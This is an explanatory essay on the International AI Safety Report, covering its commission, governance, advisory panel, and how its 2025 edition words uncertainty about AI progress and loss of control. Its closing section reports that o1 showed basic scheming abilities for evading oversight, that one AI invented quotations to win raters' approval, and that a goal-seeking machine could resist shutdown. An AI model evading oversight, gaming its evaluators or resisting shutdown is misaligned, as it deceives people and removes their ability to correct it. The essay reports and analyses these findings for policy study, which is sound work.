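# The International AI Safety Report as a Shared Evidence Base for Governments

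## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it came about

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of published research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they carry and what might reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The British government commissioned him at an international summit in November 2023. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to the Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts.

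The governments behind the Report wanted a shared body of evidence. They did not ask Bengio for the probability of a catastrophe, or for a procedure they could use to estimate it together. Whether the Report could grow into such a procedure depends partly on the terms its founders gave it, which were narrow.

### General-purpose AI

The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists writing, coding, translating languages and generating images as examples. A program that only plays chess falls outside the definition. A chatbot that drafts letters may also debug software or explain a laboratory procedure. This breadth is a large part of why such systems are difficult to make safe, because the developer does not choose each use and cannot test them all beforehand.

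The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives two reasons for the restriction: this type of AI has advanced particularly fast, and researchers have studied its risks less. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) notes that five years earlier, the leading language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week.

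### The Bletchley commission

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Around 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They talked mostly about "frontier AI", which *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. The models this definition covers change as the technology advances, so any account of frontier risks goes out of date.

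The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) identifies a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge. The participants also differed on which risks should come first. They considered misuse, loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it) and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. Some suggested that AI's wider effects on society might also pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The participants did not resolve this disagreement during the two-day summit, but every country present welcomed the idea of a report on the evidence.

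A week before the summit, the UK had published a similar discussion paper of its own, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), with Bengio among its eight expert reviewers. One government's paper is easy for another to disregard, and the proposal at Bletchley was for a report that many states would help to shape. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists 29 countries and the European Union as represented, including China and the United States, and sets out what they agreed to support. The report would summarise the best existing research without producing new material, identify priorities for further research, inform policy without recommending any, and appear before the next summit. The UK, as host, would provide the Secretariat, the staff who run the process.

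The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a press release from the summit's last day, describes Bengio as "uniquely placed" to lead the work. It calls him the world's most-cited computer scientist and notes that he founded the Mila research institute in Quebec and advised both the British government and the UN. The wording is promotional, but the credentials were real, and his tie to the UN presumably helped with states that might have distrusted a purely British choice. Bengio also came to the job with a known opinion, saying in the same release that investment in protecting the public had fallen far short of investment in AI capabilities.

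The procedures offer some protection against a Chair's leanings. They require an objective account of disagreements among experts and let Advisory Panel members record a dissent, though the Chair makes the final decision on the text. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments governments approve, as the inspiration.

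### Names, editions and numbers

The project changed its name three times in about fourteen months. It began as the "State of the Science" Report. On 1 February 2024, the British government relaunched it as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, in a press release whose headline, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, already used the eventual name. The interim version of May 2024 was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. In January 2025, the project became the International AI Safety Report, with the interim title as its subtitle.

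| Date | Publication | Summit it served | Headline number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 75 |
| January 2025 | First full edition | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 96 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update: capabilities and their implications for risk | None (between editions) | – |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update: technical safeguards and risk management | None (between editions) | – |
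| February 2026 | Second full edition | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 | Over 100 |

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) scheduled the first report in two instalments, for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The second was delayed until 29 January 2025, still in time for the Paris summit. The Key Updates are not tied to a summit. In *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that the field moves too quickly, in their view, for one publication a year. They list a Chair, 18 writers and 23 senior advisers, besides the Advisory Panel, but give no total. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) is dated 25 November 2025.

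Not everyone counted among the Report's experts was an author. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the number of experts as 100, a harmless rounding of the 96 counted in the edition itself. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) makes a more serious error by describing the second edition as authored by over 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of over 30, and the larger figure includes those who guided the work. The Report's broad support therefore comes mainly from its advisers and reviewers.

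The Report also has no permanent home. The Secretariat has been based mainly at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, with further staff at Mila. In 2025 the UK government said it would keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home.

### Three questions and a rule

Every edition covers the same three questions in the same order, though the wording varies: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage those risks. The 2024 interim report also had a separate chapter on methods for assessing AI systems.

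The International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into the same three groups in every edition. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example through scams, hacking or help with biological weapons. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, from a chatbot's false medical advice to loss of control over AI. Systemic risks come from widespread use across a society, and the effect on jobs is the example common to all editions.

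The questions don't cover the benefits of AI or the size of its risks. Bengio acknowledges in the 2025 edition that the benefits are vast but places them outside its scope, so a finance minister who wants to weigh benefits against risks will find only the risks there. The second omission matters more for the prospect of joint risk estimates, because a report can describe risks for hundreds of pages without giving a single probability.

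The Report does not recommend policy. The founding statement sets this rule, and the 2024 procedures and both full editions repeat it. The rule appeals to governments because states that oppose regulation and states that favour it can both nominate experts without agreeing to anything beyond a summary of research. The Report is still relevant to policy, since legislators can use its evidence on which safeguards work and how often they fail. Bengio is open about the policy response he hopes will follow. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that AI was still advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, and that it was up to policymakers to respond. Speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he added that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

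### The evidence dilemma

According to its 2026 edition, the Report aims to help policymakers navigate the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the resulting risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so governments must often decide before the evidence is in. Bengio wrote in 2025 that early measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump. Bengio and colleagues add that ineffective rules adopted in haste can become entrenched. In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described much the same problem, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

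Biological weapons illustrate the dilemma. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, although the tests had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. If the danger was small, the companies spent effort, and perhaps inconvenienced legitimate biologists, for little benefit. If it was large, waiting for proof would have meant waiting for an attack or something close to one.

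Bengio points to two approaches that may ease the dilemma. The first sets out in advance which safety measures will follow from which new evidence, so that a warning sign triggers a response without a fresh debate. The second requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. Participants at Bletchley had already suggested a strong version of the second, in which governments would presume certain models dangerous until proven safe. Under either approach, somebody still has to decide which evidence should trigger a response or how much proof of safety is enough, and that decision depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be.

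### Assessment, estimate and common method

Flooding is a useful comparison because people have dealt with it for a long time. Suppose two towns face each other across a river and worry about high water.

A *scientific assessment* would collect what published research shows about rainfall, the river and the flood walls. It would record that heavy storms have become more frequent, that hydrologists agree on this, and that engineers disagree about whether the old walls would hold. Both towns could accept all of these findings and still not know how worried to be.

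A *risk estimate* is a stated probability of a defined harm over a defined period, with its uncertainty. The hydrologists might put the chance of water reaching the main street at 1% in any one year, with a plausible range from 0.5% to 2%. The period matters as much as the percentage. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, with a plausible range from 14% to 45%. Suppose a new wall costs 10 million euros and would prevent a flood that does 60 million in damage. Ignoring repeat floods, the expected loss over 30 years is about 16 million at the central figure, so the wall is worth building. At the low end, the expected loss is about 8 million, so it is not. The towns could therefore agree on the assessment and make opposite decisions that are both consistent with the evidence.

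A *common method* is a set of agreed definitions, inputs and calculation steps that the towns would use to produce comparable estimates. They would decide whether "flood" means water over the bank or water in houses, which gauges to read, how many years of records to use, and how to turn the records into a probability. They might still get different answers, say 1% and 3%, but they could go through the calculations and find the step where they differed. They can't do that when each town has hired its own consultant and sees only the final figure.

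By these definitions the Report is a scientific assessment. On loss of control, for example, Bengio records in the 2025 Report that some experts consider the scenario implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. This is a useful and probably fair description of expert opinion, but a government could not use it in the calculation about the wall, because "likely" has no number attached and "several years" could mean three or eight. Yet Bengio and colleagues say that governments began the Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. That requires numerical estimates of both, which a summary of research can supply only where researchers have already produced them.

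### What states that disagree could gain

A shared assessment is the easiest of the three for divided states to support. It commits nobody to a policy and saves each government from compiling the evidence alone, which matters most to countries without AI testing institutes. States that fear AI can present their evidence to the others, and states that suspect exaggeration can insist that gaps in the evidence be recorded. This may be why countries that could not agree on priorities at Bletchley could all welcome the Report.

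Estimates are more demanding, but a sceptical state also has reasons to want them, because vague warnings are hard to rebut. If the claim is that a defined harm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening within ten years, a sceptic can attack the reasoning, or accept the figure and argue that other dangers deserve the money first. An alarmed state wants the figure because it expects a number large enough to justify expensive precautions. Both take a risk, since a government that has endorsed an estimate will have to explain itself when its policy does not match.

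The case for a common method is strongest where states would limit themselves only if others did the same. Bengio told Transformer that, as with nuclear risks, each side wants the other to follow rules. A state asked to slow its AI industry will suspect that a rival's alarming estimate is meant to gain an advantage, and a common method would let it check the estimate. But a common method would also give influence to whoever writes the definitions, and it could use test results that companies and security services would rather keep private. States may well want to check each other's estimates but resist disclosing those results.

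The Bletchley texts are mixed on whether governments should estimate risks by a common method. In the Declaration, the signatories committed themselves to a shared, evidence-based understanding of risk but left room for each country to classify risks according to its national circumstances and laws. The UK government's summary of the discussions goes further in places. It records agreement on the need for common international safety standards that are scientifically measurable, and a suggestion that governments could set standards for how often a machine may fail, measured in an observable and reproducible way. A reproducible failure rate is close to a risk estimate made by a common method. The participants left such ideas for later summits and asked Bengio to summarise the science.

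## Who sits on the advisory panel and who has the last word

The governments at Bletchley left open how much any one of them could change in the Report. The UK government settled this on 1 February 2024, when it published 33 short paragraphs of principles and procedures. Under these rules, an Advisory Panel member who objects to a sentence can put the objection on record but cannot remove the sentence.

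### The rules of February 2024

Each government that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one panel member, as do the EU and the United Nations. The rules set no qualifications for members. A government can replace its member, as Britain did between the interim report and the January 2025 edition, when Chris Johnson, who advises its science and technology department, took over from Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The rules also call for a review of the membership after each summit.

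The panel began with 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD had joined by January 2025, bringing the total to 33. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed 32 members, with no nominee from the United States.

The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being developed. The Chair presides, and members use the meetings to comment on drafts. Two meetings is a low minimum for a text that ran to more than 200 pages in January 2025, though the Chair is free to call more.

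Paragraph 17 gives the Chair the final decision on the Report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers. The panel cannot overrule or replace him.

The Secretariat's staff help to recruit the writers, convene the panel, collate the members' comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise the Chair on choosing writers and making the text suitable for policymakers. Whoever condenses thirty-odd sets of comments has some influence over which ones the Chair notices, even if they write none of the report. There is no sign that the staff have abused this influence, but it is a reason to care about who employs them.

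The rules on the Chair, the panel and disputes apply only to the first two publications, the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The UK government intended to revise them before any further report. Its web page for Bengio's panel and procedures, last updated in July 2025, records a new list of members but no new rules. The 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement, with a Chair who has ultimate responsibility and writers who have full discretion, so people seem to have kept following the old rules out of habit.

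### One disputed sentence

If a draft said that AI systems could escape human control within ten years, panel members could easily disagree over the claim. A member from a country trying to build an AI industry might think it alarmist, while another might think it too mild.

Both object at a panel meeting, and the Secretariat collates their comments with everyone else's. The Chair and the Secretariat then look for wording that the whole panel can accept. They might settle on "Experts disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control within ten years." Both members can accept this because it is true whatever happens, but it is less useful to a minister than either member's preferred wording. The principles require the Report to explain where experts disagree and why, so the writers should add the reasons, which would partly fix the problem.

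If the members still cannot agree, the Chair decides on the content without a vote. In theory he could keep a sentence that every member objected to, but the members would probably resign.

The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may add a note in a footnote or an appendix. The disputed sentence stays as the Chair left it. The rules do not specify who chooses where the note goes, which matters because a footnote appears at the disputed sentence, while readers may never turn to an appendix. They also do not specify how long the note can be or whether the Chair may reply to it. Only panel members have this right, although the rules give the writers shared credit for the Report.

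This procedure works better for words than for numbers. Suppose the draft put the chance of losing control within ten years at 5%, and a member thought 0.5% was closer to the truth. The Chair would have to pick one figure, and a footnote would record the other. Readers would see the tenfold difference, but without a common method they could not trace the reason for it. A government would also have little reason to adopt a probability that one scientist had settled over its own nominee's objection.

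### The interim report as a first trial

The interim report, published on 17 May 2024, fifteen weeks after the rules, was the first text to go through the procedure. The panel commented on the scope at the start and on the full draft later. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the short time had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and that the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly.

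A page headed "Differing views" follows his note, with two entries from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish state's research funder. In the first, he objected that the report's overall tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, the information people receive and democratic processes, and to cover the regulatory options. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

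In both entries, Seoighe objected to the report's overall impression or coverage, without identifying a claim he thought false or a study he thought the writers had misread. A printed note does little to address either objection. His second entry is closer to a request than a dissent, and on human rights it seems to have had little effect, since neither full edition has a chapter on human rights assessments.

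Only one of 32 members recorded a dissent, although the contributors to the same report wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The text itself may already reflect their disagreements, as in the rewritten sentence above, leaving members nothing to add. Some members may have lacked the time to study a full draft. Officials may also hesitate to publish an objection under their country's name, particularly if they would first need a ministry's permission. The published report does not include the members' comments, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

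Neither full edition has a "Differing views" page, and in both the reference matter directly follows the conclusion. A dissent could still appear as a footnote in the body, as the rules allow, but neither edition mentions one in its introductory pages or conclusion. The two Irish entries are therefore the only dissents in the series with their own page.

The absence of a page recording dissent is more informative for the January 2025 edition than for the February 2026 one. In January 2025 the rules on dissent still applied, and the panel had already been through the procedure once. By February 2026 the rules had formally lapsed, and Bengio and colleagues describe the panel as having "provided technical feedback only". That wording first appeared in the Key Update of October 2025, which the UK government's Secretariat helped to produce. Members who are there to give technical feedback have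 less occasion to dissent, and the 2026 account of the review process does not mention an offer to record differing views.

### Whom the governments sent

The January 2025 edition lists a post or employer beside each panel member's name. The count below classifies members by that listing, whatever their training. Those at a ministry, a state agency, a body that advises a government or an intergovernmental organisation count as officials, and those at a university, research institute or non-profit centre count as researchers.

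| Type of post | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 20 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States, EU, OECD, UN |
| Researchers | 10 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Rwanda, South Korea, Spain |
| Company staff | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |

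Five of these classifications are judgement calls. Ireland's member works for a research funder, the Dutch member works for a scientific council that advises the government, and the Ukrainian member chairs an expert committee on AI. Counting all three as researchers would leave 17 officials. Indonesia's and Rwanda's members work at centres that may be close to the state, and counting all five as officials would give 22. Officials are a majority of the 33 members on any of these counts, though by only one on the lowest.

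An official can also be an excellent scientist, as with Canada's member, Chief Science Advisor Mona Nemer. A research post doesn't guarantee independence from the state. China's member, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. China can still treat his comments as those of an academic. That is harder for the United States with Saif Khan, its nominee in January 2025, because he worked at the Department of Commerce. The July 2025 panel list for Bengio's Report names a different American, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department.

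Japan's member is Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Mexico and the Philippines also nominated people from companies, LobsterTel and CirroLytix respectively. None of these companies is a leading developer of general-purpose AI, but the rules don't bar a government from nominating someone who works for one.

### Writers, advisers and reviewers

The 96 experts of the January 2025 edition are the Chair, 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers and 30 writers, counting the scientific lead and the lead writer as writers. The total does not include outside reviewers.

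The writers' employers are much more concentrated geographically than the panel's. Twelve of the 30 writers worked at American universities, including three at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two each at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Five more were at British institutions. One worked at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, and one at a university in Hong Kong. None had a home institution in Africa, Latin America or India, although governments in all three had members on the panel.

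The 2026 writing group had a similar makeup, with a larger share from British institutions. Nine of its 33 writers were at American universities and at least ten were at British universities, institutes and research organisations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was again the only writer at an organisation in mainland China. The senior advisers of January 2025 came from a somewhat wider range of places, including Brazil, Chile, South Korea and Tsinghua University in Beijing, but nine of the 32 were at American universities.

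This partly reflects where researchers study the most advanced models. A Chair with a few months to produce a draft will also tend to recruit people whose work he knows. As a result, a Nigerian or Chilean expert could object to a paragraph, but the people who first chose which studies to discuss were largely in North America and western Europe.

Bengio, the Chair, chose experts with differing views on the dangers of AI, which suggests that he did not want the report to present only his own. His advisers in January 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of such warnings. Narayanan's collaborator Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

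For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. The writers then sent a full draft to the Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. At this stage, a government's nominee therefore has the same formal standing as a reviewer from a charity or an AI company. But the nominee also attends the panel's meetings and, at least under the 2024 rules, had the right to a note of dissent.

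The number of civil society reviewers grew from 19 organisations in January 2025 to 30 in February 2026, with additions such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. Five of the 2026 organisations also had a staff member among the writers: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The reviewer and the writer were presumably different people, but review by a writer's own employer is a weaker check than review by an uninvolved organisation.

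### Reviews by the companies

For the interim report, Bengio excluded contributions from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, but Kitano and two other company employees still sat on the panel because their governments had chosen them. In the same closing note, Bengio noted that companies had driven most of the recent advances and also published research on reducing risks, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

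Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was not listed, although Bengio wrote a special note in that edition about the test results of its new model, o3. OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 edition, when the number of companies grew to 18. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer to review the 2025 edition, is not listed in the 2026 edition.

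There is a good argument for asking AI companies to comment, since they know things about their models that nobody else has published and can catch technical errors. But a company also has an interest in how the Report describes its products, particularly where the writers assess whether its safeguards work. The writers can ignore the companies' comments, which protects the text to some extent. The reference list also helps, since an asterisk marks any source that an AI company published, and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. This shows readers when a claim rests on a company's own research, but not what the companies asked the writers to change. Publishing the companies' comments with the writers' replies would remove most of the suspicion about the companies' influence.

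The 2024 principles also require openness about the interests of everyone who contributes. The contributor lists give each person's employer and sometimes a later move, such as when senior adviser Pascale Fung left for Meta, but not whether a professor consults for an AI company or owns shares in one. Other scientific bodies do more, according to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* in Tech Policy Press. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence, which would still be an improvement on listing employers.

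### Independence and ownership

The UK government and the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, have described the governments' part in the Report inconsistently. When the panel began work, UK government publicity quoted Bengio promising that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". The official page for the interim report describes the panel as having overseen the work, although the rules assign that task to the Chair. A year later the UK government claimed that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition.

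That last claim is too strong. Most panel members were officials. The panel commented on the draft, and the writers used some of its comments, as they did with the companies' comments. A defensible version would be that governments and companies influenced the report but did not control it.

What a government agrees to by taking part is similarly ambiguous. The 2024 and 2025 disclaimers said the Report did not represent the views of the governments that supported it, while the 2026 disclaimer says it "does not necessarily represent" them. Yet a November 2025 press release, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), describes the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The release for the February 2026 edition, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, is more careful, describing the Report as "backed by an Expert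 Advisory Panel" of people nominated by those countries and organisations. The status of the panel members is also unclear. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* calls Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, "Australia's representative". The catalogue entry for the same edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists him and other panel members as authors, although they gave only technical feedback.

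Governments do not approve the Report's text, so a government can cite it when it is useful and disown any passage it finds inconvenient. Governments cannot disown the IPCC's summaries in this way, because they approve those line by line.

Critics had identified this trade-off by August 2024, when Pouget, Dennis and colleagues published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, based on a workshop held the previous month by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. They objected that the British government had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control, and that the few dozen countries involved were largely rich ones. The UK government maintains that the Chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be right, because the government published the rules on the day it unveiled the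 panel, so the members probably accepted a finished text. Two of the paper's co-authors also worked on the Report. Ng was already one of its writers, and Scott Singer joined the writing group for 2026.

Pouget and colleagues did not want governments to take over the text. They thought that drafting with policymakers builds acceptance but is slow and lets political interests dilute the findings, especially when a report assigns probabilities to future scenarios. They proposed two reports, one under the UN with states closely involved and an annual one on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) later suggested a compromise for the UN, in which experts would draft the annual report and an advisory council could add footnotes. This resembles the device in Bengio's rules.

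For a summary of research, giving the Chair the last word seems better. It allowed a draft to become a published report in months, and readers can hold one person responsible for the wording. Probabilities are a harder problem, because governments will negotiate over each figure if they have to approve it, but none has to accept a figure the Chair decides. Governments could agree on a common method beforehand and leave the experts to apply it, but the 2024 rules include no such arrangement.

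### The British host

Britain chose the Chair, published the rules, pays for much of the administration and owns the text. The rules made the first two publications Crown copyright, meaning the British state holds the rights, and the 2026 edition is still marked "Crown owned". This restricts little in practice, because the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy, translate and adapt the Report, even commercially, as long as they acknowledge the source. A government that distrusted Britain could reprint the whole text with its own commentary.

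The forewords are a more visible sign of ownership. Each of the three reports opens with messages from the Chair, a British minister and a minister of the country hosting the next summit, which was South Korea, then France, then India. The ministers promote their own priorities, and in 2026 the British minister wrote of building trust and enabling adoption. The messages are signed and separate from the scientific text, so a reader is unlikely to confuse the two.

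The Secretariat matters more because its staff handle the panel's comments. In February 2026, nine of its 14 members worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, and the other five worked at Mila. The contact address was still at a British ministry. Bengio wrote that the UK's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him, and nothing in the published editions suggests that the UK broke that agreement. But the independence depends on the UK's goodwill, since no treaty or independent budget protects it.

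Pouget and colleagues named three possible successors to the British arrangement. The network of national AI safety institutes would be the obvious choice, but its own future was uncertain. The OECD has long experience with work of this kind but a rather exclusive membership. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. They advised keeping the British arrangement until a replacement was ready.

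## How the January 2025 report states disagreement and uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio had the final say over the January 2025 edition, and on its most contested questions he and the writers recorded that experts disagreed. They explain in the introduction that scientists were still working towards a consensus on the risks of advanced AI. In many cases they therefore describe the state of research rather than put forward a confident view.

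The January 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, when one of the most capable models was o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. The report's findings about AI abilities apply to the systems of that winter. How the report words uncertainty still matters, because it affects how much a government can do with such a report beyond quoting it.

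### How fast AI would improve

According to the key findings, progress in "the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". The chapter on future capabilities contains the stronger claim that expert opinion and the available evidence both support each of the slow, rapid and extremely rapid trajectories.

Most of what the International AI Safety Report treats as agreed concerns the past. General-purpose AI had improved quickly, often beyond experts' expectations. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems ranging from primary school to competition level, AI systems scored about 5% at its release in 2021, and o1 scored 94.8% three years later. Developers had been using about four times as much computation for training each year. At that rate, computation grows 64-fold in three years and about 16,000-fold in seven, which roughly fits the report's projections that the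 largest models would use 100 times more by the end of 2026 than in 2023, and 10,000 times more by 2030. The report cites Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who examined four physical limits on training, including electricity, chips and data, and judged growth on this scale feasible.

Researchers disagreed about how much more capable AI would become with more computation. They had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and performance on broad tasks such as predicting the next word of a text. These had held while computation grew by factors of a million to a billion, but the report notes that they are based on observation and nothing guarantees they will continue. Some researchers argued that more scaling, combined with refinements, could produce AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. Others replied that AI systems partly memorise their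 answers and lack common sense and causal reasoning, and that fixing these problems would take new ideas. The chapter cites publications for both positions.

The report also covers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same open-ended engineering tasks from AI research. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. People who expect extremely rapid progress can cite the agents' performance, but sceptics can reply that most research projects take longer than eight hours.

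The report calls the recent pace "rapid", which gives some idea of the middle trajectory, but it sets no boundary between that trajectory and the other two. It rates growth in computation until 2030 as "likely feasible", a slowdown after that as more likely than not, and sudden breakthroughs as rare but impossible to rule out. It does not combine these judgements into a likelihood for each trajectory, or state how many experts expected each one. As a result, almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved the sentence wrong. Bengio hinted at a view only outside the chapter, in the Chair's late note on OpenAI's o3, where he wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

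Readers could also draw opposite lessons from the same graph. One graph in the report is headed with the message that next-word prediction improves predictably with more computation. Ali Knott, of Victoria University of Wellington, repeated the message in seminar slides (Knott, in *2025 AI Safety Report*) and added that there were "clearly diminishing returns". Both descriptions can be right, since performance can improve predictably in smaller and smaller steps.

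### Loss of control

The executive summary reports broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of 2024 lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In the chapter on loss of control, this agreement applies only to the "active" kind, in which an AI system works to undermine human oversight. The chapter also describes a "passive" kind, in which people trust AI systems too much or hand decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to supervise. The passive kind requires less capable AI, and the chapter notes that researchers have studied it very little. A reader of the summary would wrongly assume that the consensus covered both kinds.

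The January 2025 report describes three camps on the likelihood of future loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider the likelihood modest but worth attention because of the severity. These positions and the period they cover differ between parts of the report.

| Part of the January 2025 edition | Period | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Key findings (together with job losses, hacking and biological attacks) | Decades, or the next few years | Two |
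| Executive summary | The next several years | Three |
| Summary box of the chapter | None | Three |
| Main text of the chapter (active loss of control only) | The next several years | Three |
| Conclusion (together with mass unemployment and terrorism) | Decades, or the next few years | Two |

An expert who thinks loss of control is 30 years away would call it "implausible" if the question covers only the next several years, but not if it has no time limit. A minister who read only the key findings would learn that some experts thought the risk was decades away, but not that anyone considered it implausible.

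The chapter's sentence setting out the camps cites no source, so a reader cannot look up who belongs to which camp or why. The third camp is defined by both a probability and the advice that the risk deserves attention, which people in the "likely" camp presumably also accept. Loss of control is loosely defined too. The report includes outcomes as severe as human extinction, but it compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. Two experts could disagree about the likelihood because they have different events in mind.

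The report's evidence on loss of control is more informative than its list of differing views. The report divides the question into whether AI will gain the capabilities to undermine control and whether it would use them. On capabilities, it cites tests by an organisation commissioned by OpenAI, which found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing goals by evading oversight. On use, it describes a study in which people with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to make its summaries more convincing by inventing quotations, instead of making them more accurate.

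The chapter also discusses mathematical arguments that most goals are easier to reach without an overseer who might interfere. It illustrates this with an imaginary coffee-fetching machine that has a reason to resist being switched off: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". It credits the line only to "one researcher", although it comes from Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the edition. The chapter then describes weaknesses in these arguments. Some key models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training, and they rely on the idea that AI systems have "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly.

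The most useful statements in the chapter are conditional. The report considered it unlikely that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case it could not rule this out. A government could turn these statements into a risk estimate by supplying its own probabilities.

One imaginary ministry puts the chance of extremely rapid progress at 10%. It thinks the dangerous capabilities would follow in 50% of such cases and arrive in 5% of the others, so its estimate for the capabilities is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that AI with these capabilities would use them to escape control, which makes its estimate for loss of control 1.9%. A second imaginary ministry puts the same four probabilities at 40%, 80%, 10% and 60%. Its estimates are 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 38%, for the capabilities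 and about 23% for loss of control.

The second estimate is twelve times the first, yet neither ministry has contradicted the chapter. If the ministries had worked through the same steps together, they could trace a factor of four to their different views on capabilities and a factor of three to their different views on whether AI would use those capabilities. They would then know which research might settle the disagreement.

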